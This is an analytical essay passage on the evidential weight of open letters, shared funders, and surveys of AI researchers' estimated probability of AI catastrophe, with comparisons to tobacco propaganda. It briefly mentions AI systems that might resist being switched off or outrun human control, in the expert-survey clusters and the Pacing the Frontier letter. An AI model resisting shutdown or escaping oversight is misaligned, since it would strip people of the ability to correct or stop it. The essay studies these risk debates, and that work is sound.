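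### What signers had in mind

Kenneth Chang of the New York Times interviewed signers of the Darwin statement, and The Panda's Thumb's *Few Biologists but Many Evangelicals Sign Anti-Evolution Petition* quotes the results. Several said their doubts began when they became more involved with Christian churches. The institute had cited Stanley Salthe, an atheist, as proof that not all signers were religious conservatives. Salthe told Chang he had signed "in irritation" because he thought evolutionary biologists were suppressing competing ideas. He did not find intelligent design convincing either.

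People signed the best-known letter about AI for equally varied reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explains that the pause would apply only to the largest developers' most advanced work, and cites a 1975 conference where biologists agreed to restrict some genetic experiments. More than 50,000 people signed the letter within two months.

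In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. Almost none had signed with much hope of getting a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer had not read the whole letter. Many wanted to alert regulators and the public, and one thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

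Struckman and Kupiec were students writing a course paper without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people they contacted took part. Those who replied may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. Even so, the replies weaken the common defence that a petition's signature count is at least a minimum for the number of people who hold its view. Vardi, for example, signed a text he mostly rejected. The interviews do support a more general claim, since everyone who took part thought AI companies were moving too fast.

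The list also left out people who were more worried than most signers. The blogger Zvi reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. A reader who used the list to count people who feared extinction would therefore have included many who did not and missed one of the best-known who did.

### Vague texts and long lists

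Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which many people considered the three most advanced AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time noted that Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "godfather of AI", had also signed. Unlike many signers of the pause letter, these people had explicitly endorsed concern about extinction. But people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign, and they didn't have to agree on any remedy.

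The Center for AI Safety kept its statement to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. A columnist in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) found the statement thin and complained that it distracted from present harms such as propaganda and bias.

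The Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Religious leaders have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control such a system, so their signatures are better evidence about public support, which was one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

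In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon do much of AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing that development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

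The signers' comments show that people with very different views could sign the same text. In Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, one OpenAI employee says he is not in favour of stopping, while another says the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He suspected the public would read "emerging risks" as today's security problems, while many signers meant the destruction of humanity.

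Zvi, who supports the statement, agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous. He thinks this was the right choice because a more explicit text would have lost many signatures. But the ambiguity makes the number of signatures harder to interpret, because organisers can lengthen a list either by persuading more people or by asking them to agree to less.

### Who signed, and who checked

Most readers can't confirm that thousands of strangers signed a statement. The organisers of the pause letter had to deal with concerns about fake signatures soon after publishing it. For the 2023 extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety verified signers by email and published only names that met a certain standard of prominence. Email checks make a list more reliable, while selecting for prominence makes it more impressive but doesn't show how many less prominent experts agreed.

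*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) records that statement's 1,134 signers as of launch day. Of these, 867 gave names that outsiders could try to match to jobs. The other 267 were anonymous, so readers had to trust the organisers. The signers included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

This list has an unusually clear denominator, because the signers had to work for a small number of companies. Zvi reproduces a count that used LinkedIn figures for the number of employees at each:

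| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The Google row is unreliable. Its count of 10,219 employees is far too low for all of Google and seems to cover only DeepMind, the company's AI division, but the signers included at least one person from Google Cloud. The figures also come from the evening of launch day, before some employees had time to decide. As with the Oregon Petition, they don't show that the other 96% disagreed.

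These signers had much more relevant expertise than the Oregon signers. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, who can see unreleased systems that outside academics can't. But recruiters and salespeople also signed, and the signers were not independent of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. By Goldman's reasoning, 533 signatures from a company whose chief executive has signed are much weaker evidence than 533 separate judgements, though probably stronger than one.

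### What signing costs

A signature is more informative when someone who didn't believe the text would have a strong reason not to sign. The heads of AI companies have mixed incentives. Few businesses advertise that their products might cause human extinction, but such a warning can also make a product seem powerful, and rules can protect established companies from new competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported government licences for makers of the largest models around the time he signed the extinction statement. He may have been sincerely worried and also have expected to do well under a licensing system.

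*Pacing the Frontier* required even less of its signers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry's position is that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. If that is true, a worried employee should ask the government to help all the companies slow down together. But an executive who only wanted to look responsible could also sign, because the statement did not require his company to give up anything. The 267 anonymous signatures may mean that some employees feared consequences or just disliked publicity.

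A 2024 letter had only 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns publicly, and asked companies to stop using agreements that banned criticism about risks. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. People who criticise their employer in public risk more than people who sign a statement their employer supports. These 13 signatures are therefore better evidence of sincerity than most of the 50,000 on the superintelligence statement, though not necessarily better evidence that the signers were right.

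Opponents of restrictions collect names too. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter that Microsoft led in July 2026, called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter opposed possible government limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its 235 signers were companies, including Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, and many of them could expect to profit from wider use of AI. They argued that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they could not find in a closed one. That argument deserves an answer whoever makes it, but the number of signers adds little to it, especially since nobody knows how many companies declined to sign.

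OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The positions are compatible, since a company can favour open models today and want a way to slow research later. OpenAI could also endorse both without changing what it was doing.

### Counting the people who did not sign

Signed lists can refute the common claim that no serious expert worries about extinction from AI. Hinton's signature is enough to do this, and a thousand more names make no logical difference. Dembski used the same defence for the Darwin list. But almost any scientific conclusion has some qualified critics, so an outsider learns fairly little from finding a few of them. The AI statements are harder to dismiss because people at the top of the field signed them, but an outsider still can't tell from them how many of the signatories' colleagues agree.

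Researchers can use a survey to estimate what share of experts agree with a claim. They define a group, choose whom to ask without knowing their views, and put the same question to everyone, including people who would never sign a petition. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI developers could agree to stop, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and the result depends on whom the researchers invited. But readers can see that 7% did not agree, which they could not learn from a petition signed by the 47 who did.

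Surveys also miss the views of people who don't reply. Suppose researchers write to 1,000 specialists, 400 reply, and 240 of those say they are worried. The headline figure would be 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the people who didn't reply were worried, to 84%, if all of them were. A petition signed by 240 of the same 1,000 people would leave a range from 24% to 100%, and even the lower figure would assume that the signers agreed with the text. Researchers can narrow the survey's range by sending reminders or by checking whether those who replied differ in seniority or speciality from those who didn't. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers, and its results are a better guide to opinion in the field than any of the letters.

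## Common funding behind separate expert voices

Readers can easily see that 533 Anthropic employees share an employer, but they are less likely to notice that a testing group, a forecasting institute and a journalism centre share a donor, because each has its own name and staff. If all three sound worried about AI, or all sound relaxed about it, a reader may count them as independent experts even though one funder's choices helped bring them all to the reader's attention.

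### Twenty experts who count as two

Goldman's quotient applies to agreement on a yes-or-no claim. For numerical estimates, statisticians can calculate how many independent experts would provide as much information as a given group. Suppose that every expert is equally accurate and none leans consistently high or low. Let σ² be the variance of each expert's error (its average square), and let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, ranging from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

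Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². When someone averages n estimates, the private mistakes tend to cancel and their variance shrinks to (1 − ρ)σ²/n, but the shared part stays as large as before. An average of m wholly independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two totals equal gives the effective number of independent experts, a result that Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, published:

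m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, m is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more experts with the same correlation can never raise m above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. But adding one equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.9, if the reader gave her estimate its proper weight. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, m for 20 experts is about 7.

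Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects measured correlations between experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures for economic modelling ran from 0.82 to 0.96. These figures compare the experts' judgements, not their errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth, so putting these figures into the formula would exaggerate the problem. Nobody can calculate ρ for AI catastrophe, because nobody yet knows the errors.

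Experts can make correlated errors without sharing a funder. As Broomell and Budescu note, experts often have similar training, look at the same data, use the same statistical tools and hear each other's opinions. A funder can strengthen several of these links at once and can also influence which experts the public hears from.

### The tobacco companies' research committee

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* told its millions of readers that cigarettes caused cancer. A study published the next year found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes what the tobacco companies did next. It relies mainly on a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who drew on industry documents that came out through lawsuits in the 1990s.

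The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and agreed in December 1953 to use science to fight the scientific evidence against smoking. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. Its stated purpose was to support research on smoking and health, but it mainly looked for, funded and promoted work that cast doubt on the danger. That year it sent a pamphlet, "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The companies' own researchers had already linked smoking to health risks, so the campaign was deliberate deception, unlike the sincere imitation common in belief movements.

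We cannot tell from the history alone how much the committee delayed action, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore simulated the strategy. In their model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Scientists who favour the new treatment try it, share their results and revise their opinions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Policymakers run no trials and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that make the new treatment look worse.

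Nobody in the model fakes a result. But if the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will record fewer than five successes by chance. With twenty scientists testing the treatment, the propagandist would have about five such studies to use each round. Under many of the model's settings, the scientists become more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite.

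Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists and when the studies were larger. With 1,000 patients in each study, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way. When there were more scientists but policymakers still listened to the same few, the policymakers often did worse, because the propagandist had more results that pointed the wrong way by chance to choose from.

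In another version, the propagandist paid for his own studies and hid the unhelpful ones. This worked best when the studies were very small. With money for 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures. Even so, selectively sharing other people's work often misled policymakers more. A journalist who reported one result for each side every round, without meaning to mislead anyone, also slowed policymakers' acceptance of the truth.

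The policymakers in this model are unusually trusting. They treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them, and they count a study twice if they hear about it from two people. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not defeat him. A reader who knew who paid for the 1954 pamphlet would have had good reason to ask which studies it left out.

### Choosing people instead of results

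A funder can also bias a field without hiding anything. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use medical history and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting any individual in it. Such bias requires only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards merit.

Suppose half of a field uses a lenient method that tends to find a product safe, and half uses a strict one that tends to find it harmful. The manufacturer funds only the lenient researchers, so each of them can train two students while each strict researcher trains one. If students keep their teachers' methods, the lenient share rises from 50% to 67% in one generation and to 89% in three, even though nobody has taken a bribe or changed their mind. The same arithmetic applies to a charity that funds people who share its worries.

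### Who pays for the warnings

The largest funder of work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They support effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. That post and a grant record, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, include these commitments:

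| Recipient | Work | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Research on alignment | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | Over $70 million over two years |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI progress | $68 million over three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Methods and forecasts, including existential risk | $10.1 million over three years |

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what each main funder gave in 2025. Its figures add up to about $550 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient. Under its projections for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to about 56%, partly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, was growing quickly. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another.

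Coefficient's share of the money does not give the value of ρ in the formula, because two grantees may disagree about nearly everything, and two people with different funders may have learned their views from the same book. But Coefficient also influences training. According to the digest, it supports BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. In its post, Coefficient recommends BlueDot to newcomers and tells people who want full-time work that its grantees are hiring. Someone could therefore learn the subject on a course Coefficient supports and then work for an organisation it funds. This is a sensible way to build a new field, but the people trained and hired through it are likely to share some mistakes.

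AI researchers and the journalists who quote them can share a funder. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism acknowledges that most of its funding came from Coefficient as of 2025, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Coefficient's grant archive lists two awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting. Even if that is true, an article by a Tarbell-funded journalist that quotes a Coefficient-funded researcher does not amount to two wholly separate warnings.

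### Money from AI companies and investors

AI companies and their founders also fund research. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to health and farming programmes that use Anthropic's Claude, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast that it would give $250 million in 2026. A safety researcher it funds would depend on a funder whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

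This dependence may soon spread. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies.

Money in politics is easier to trace, though only partly. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the largest donors, having given $25 million together. Public First Action, which supports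 stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The Public First network spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 elections and the Leading the Future network spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both stressed that they are independent of the political groups. It also says that OpenAI's policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving Leading the Future.

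Leading the Future shows how one political network can speak under several names, although its adverts are not expert testimony. It works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. The names suggest opposite loyalties, but both committees serve the network's aims on AI. Some of the adverts the Los Angeles Times quoted did not mention AI, and one praised an Oregon congresswoman for "fighting for local jobs".

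Critics of regulation and critics of the companies can both keep their donors secret. Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, opposes state AI laws and can run adverts on issues without saying who paid for them. On the other side, the group that Anthropic supports has received millions from undisclosed donors. Coefficient publishes many of its grants, so its grantees are easier to accuse of a conflict of interest than people whose funders are secret.

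### The allegations about METR

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that it had a hidden conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Bass claimed that this stake helps fund Coefficient and a related foundation, which support METR and alarming journalism about AI. He also claimed that favourable safety reviews and the journalism in turn raise the stake's value. Protos reported the claims without checking them.

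Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Berger said the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. Tuna had earlier said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that the stake was moved to a non-profit vehicle because the couple wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and hoped to dispel the perception of a conflict. The stake was then worth about $500 million. METR says it has never taken payment for assessing a named company. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR also refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and their employees, though it accepts free use of their models. METR's other funders include the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts.

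These replies answer the charge of personal enrichment better than the charge of a shared interest. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. But Bass's theory also requires METR to treat Anthropic leniently, and tracing the money cannot show whether it did. METR's findings would be better evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to what its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. If METR published something embarrassing to Anthropic, the allegation would look weaker.

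### Shared money and shared belief

A funder and its grantees may share views because they held them before any money changed hands. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its evidence includes grants, past jobs, political donations and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. For example, it says Encode AI, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, received money from two funders connected with effective altruism. These ties show that many of the people involved knew and supported one another, but they would probably look much the same if people who sincerely feared AI had found each other and worked together openly.

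The charge against Anthropic has the same weakness. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic used fear to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. Zvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would be strange if fear were good marketing. This discouragement is only moderate evidence, because a company that benefits from some alarm might still want to control who raises it. Anthropic also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

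Even if every grantee is sincere, counting them can mislead. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers who formed their views independently, 100 fear a catastrophe. A funder supports 80 of those 100 and five of the other 900, and journalists interview only people with grants. The public then hears from 85 experts, 94% of whom are worried, compared with 10% of the field. The 94% mostly reflects the funder's choice of whom to support, even though the funder changed nobody's opinion.

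The grants did not make those 80 people's arguments any better or worse. In the tobacco simulation, every study the propagandist passed on was real, but policymakers were misled because they saw an unfair sample. An outsider who learns that several experts share a funder should therefore count them as fewer voices, not conclude that they are wrong. He can then look for people with a different source of income who have reached the same conclusion. Worried employees of AI companies are useful because Coefficient does not pay their salaries, though many of them have read the same authors as its grantees.

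He can also look for findings that the funder would not have wanted. Sam Altman gave $14 million towards a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, an idea he had supported as a response to AI's effects on the economy. The researchers followed 3,000 lower-income people for three years and gave about a third of them $1,000 a month. Observer reports that the money gave people more choice about work and housing but did not solve deeper problems such as chronic illness. Altman has since said that he believes less strongly in universal basic income. Because the study found limits to an idea he had supported, his funding is a poor reason to dismiss it.

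### The superforecasters' low estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute may have produced a similar finding about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's records show about $17.8 million in grants to the institute, including $6.3 million for early research, $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts and $100,000 for a forecasting benchmark. The Stanford Review says Coefficient provides most of the institute's funding. Yet in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, selected for measured accuracy on short-range questions, put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts did.

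This result was awkward for a funder that treats AI as one of the world's most important dangers. An institute that only wanted to please its funder could have surveyed AI experts and left out the superforecasters. Open Philanthropy still kept funding the institute's work. It awarded a $75,000 prize for the write-up, paid $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI, and made the $10.1 million commitment in 2025.

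However, the funder had some reasons to welcome the result. The same study contained the experts' higher estimates, which people who fear AI could quote instead. Someone who cares deeply about future generations may also think that even a small chance of extinction justifies a large budget. And a funder looks more trustworthy when its grantees publish results it dislikes. The low estimates are good evidence that the institute can contradict its main funder, but not that the superforecasters were right.

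They do not seem to have reduced the funder's concern about AI. Coefficient plans to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. It attributes the urgency to faster progress in AI and to experts who now expect transformative systems sooner.

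## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament earned their title on short-range questions, where anyone could later compare their probabilities with what happened. Testing stated probabilities this way requires many forecasts with known outcomes, whereas a p(doom) is a single forecast whose outcome is not yet known.

### How to grade a probability

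A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten, and three people forecast the chance of rain each day. Ann says 50% every day. Ben says 80% on five days, and it rains on four of them. He says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. Carl says 100% when Ben says 80%, and 0% when Ben says 20%.

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are much more useful for planning a picnic, and a scoring rule gives him a better score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. When Ben says 80%, he scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, so he scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry.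 Lower is better on both.

| Forecaster | Calibrated | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Carl | No | 0.20 | Infinite |

Carl beats Ann on the Brier score, but the logarithmic score never forgives him for giving 0% to something that happened. Under both rules a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she really believes. If the true chance is p and she says q, her expected Brier score is

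p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is luck that she can't avoid, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong number.

### What a p(doom) refers to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. Toby Ord's well-known 10% was for a hundred years, which works out to about 1% per decade if the yearly risk is constant. At 10% per decade, the risk over a century would be 65%.

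People who state probabilities of AI catastrophe may have different events in mind. Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that leave people alive. The largest surveys ask about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Katja Grace, who leads those surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents give is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they were thinking of something else, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

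*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more exact questionnaire. It asked 272 experts about outcomes by 2030 and gave examples of catastrophic ones, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic if nothing special were done. Someone can check these answers in a few years. But the two thresholds describe very different harms. A bad year for cybercrime might cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and a headline about "catastrophic outcomes" would hide that difference.

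A figure reported as the probability of an event is sometimes the answer to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of that scenario. The expected share and the probability can be very different. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of most of the panel choosing it would be zero. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism from a blogger called titotal.

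A risk estimate given in words avoids false precision, but nobody can score its accuracy. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader might take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 40%. Numbers don't solve this completely, because people can view similar figures differently. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% and considered herself an optimist.

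### The AI Impacts surveys

Famous people's estimates are a poor guide to what people in the field think. Nanda's estimate comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the series' makers approached people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative.

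AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published at the leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about human extinction or similar disempowerment.

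| Cause and time span | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave extinction through loss of control of AI (the last row) a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general (the first row). This is inconsistent, because the first row's event includes the last row's and so must be at least as likely. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

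Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* it didn't reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling probably reflects a small change in opinion. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024, 51% did across all three wordings. If most of the answers near the middle are either 5% or 10%, a few respondents in a hundred can double the median by changing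 their answers. Because the survey was run in 2024, it also doesn't capture how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

### Answers from the people who answered

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. People who fear AI might be more likely to reply. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up.

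This makes it unlikely that worried activists produced the 5%, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias. A researcher who thinks talk of superhuman machines is silly may ignore a survey on the future of AI, or may never have entered the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. People who expect very powerful AI are more likely to give a real chance to either a very good or a very bad outcome.

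*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording and answer format differed from the original, but most of the gap between this result and that of the AI Impacts survey presumably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

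In a 2023 study described by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues told some college graduates the odds of various rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in a different way. A drop of six full orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Because the same people got both the examples and the odds format, the result as described doesn't show which of them mattered.

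Grace doubts that this effect undermines her surveys. She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or higher than those of other respondents, though one might expect further thought to bring rare events to mind and lower their estimates. She also knows of only one observation of the effect. These are fair points, but AI Impacts could settle the matter for its own respondents by giving a random half of them the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

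Survey answers also depend on whether respondents are prompted about a particular risk. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median of 10%, since people can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else. But newspaper readers would get very different impressions of the profession from "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster" and "3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction."

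In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking them for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and those in the other saw it as an agent that might resist.

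Field found that the less concerned experts knew less of the vocabulary of AI safety, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for that explanation is thin. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of very different goals to require the same steps, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the term, just as believers in astrology are more likely to know its vocabulary. Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, which for some was an argument for taking AI risk seriously, but respondents' views barely changed.

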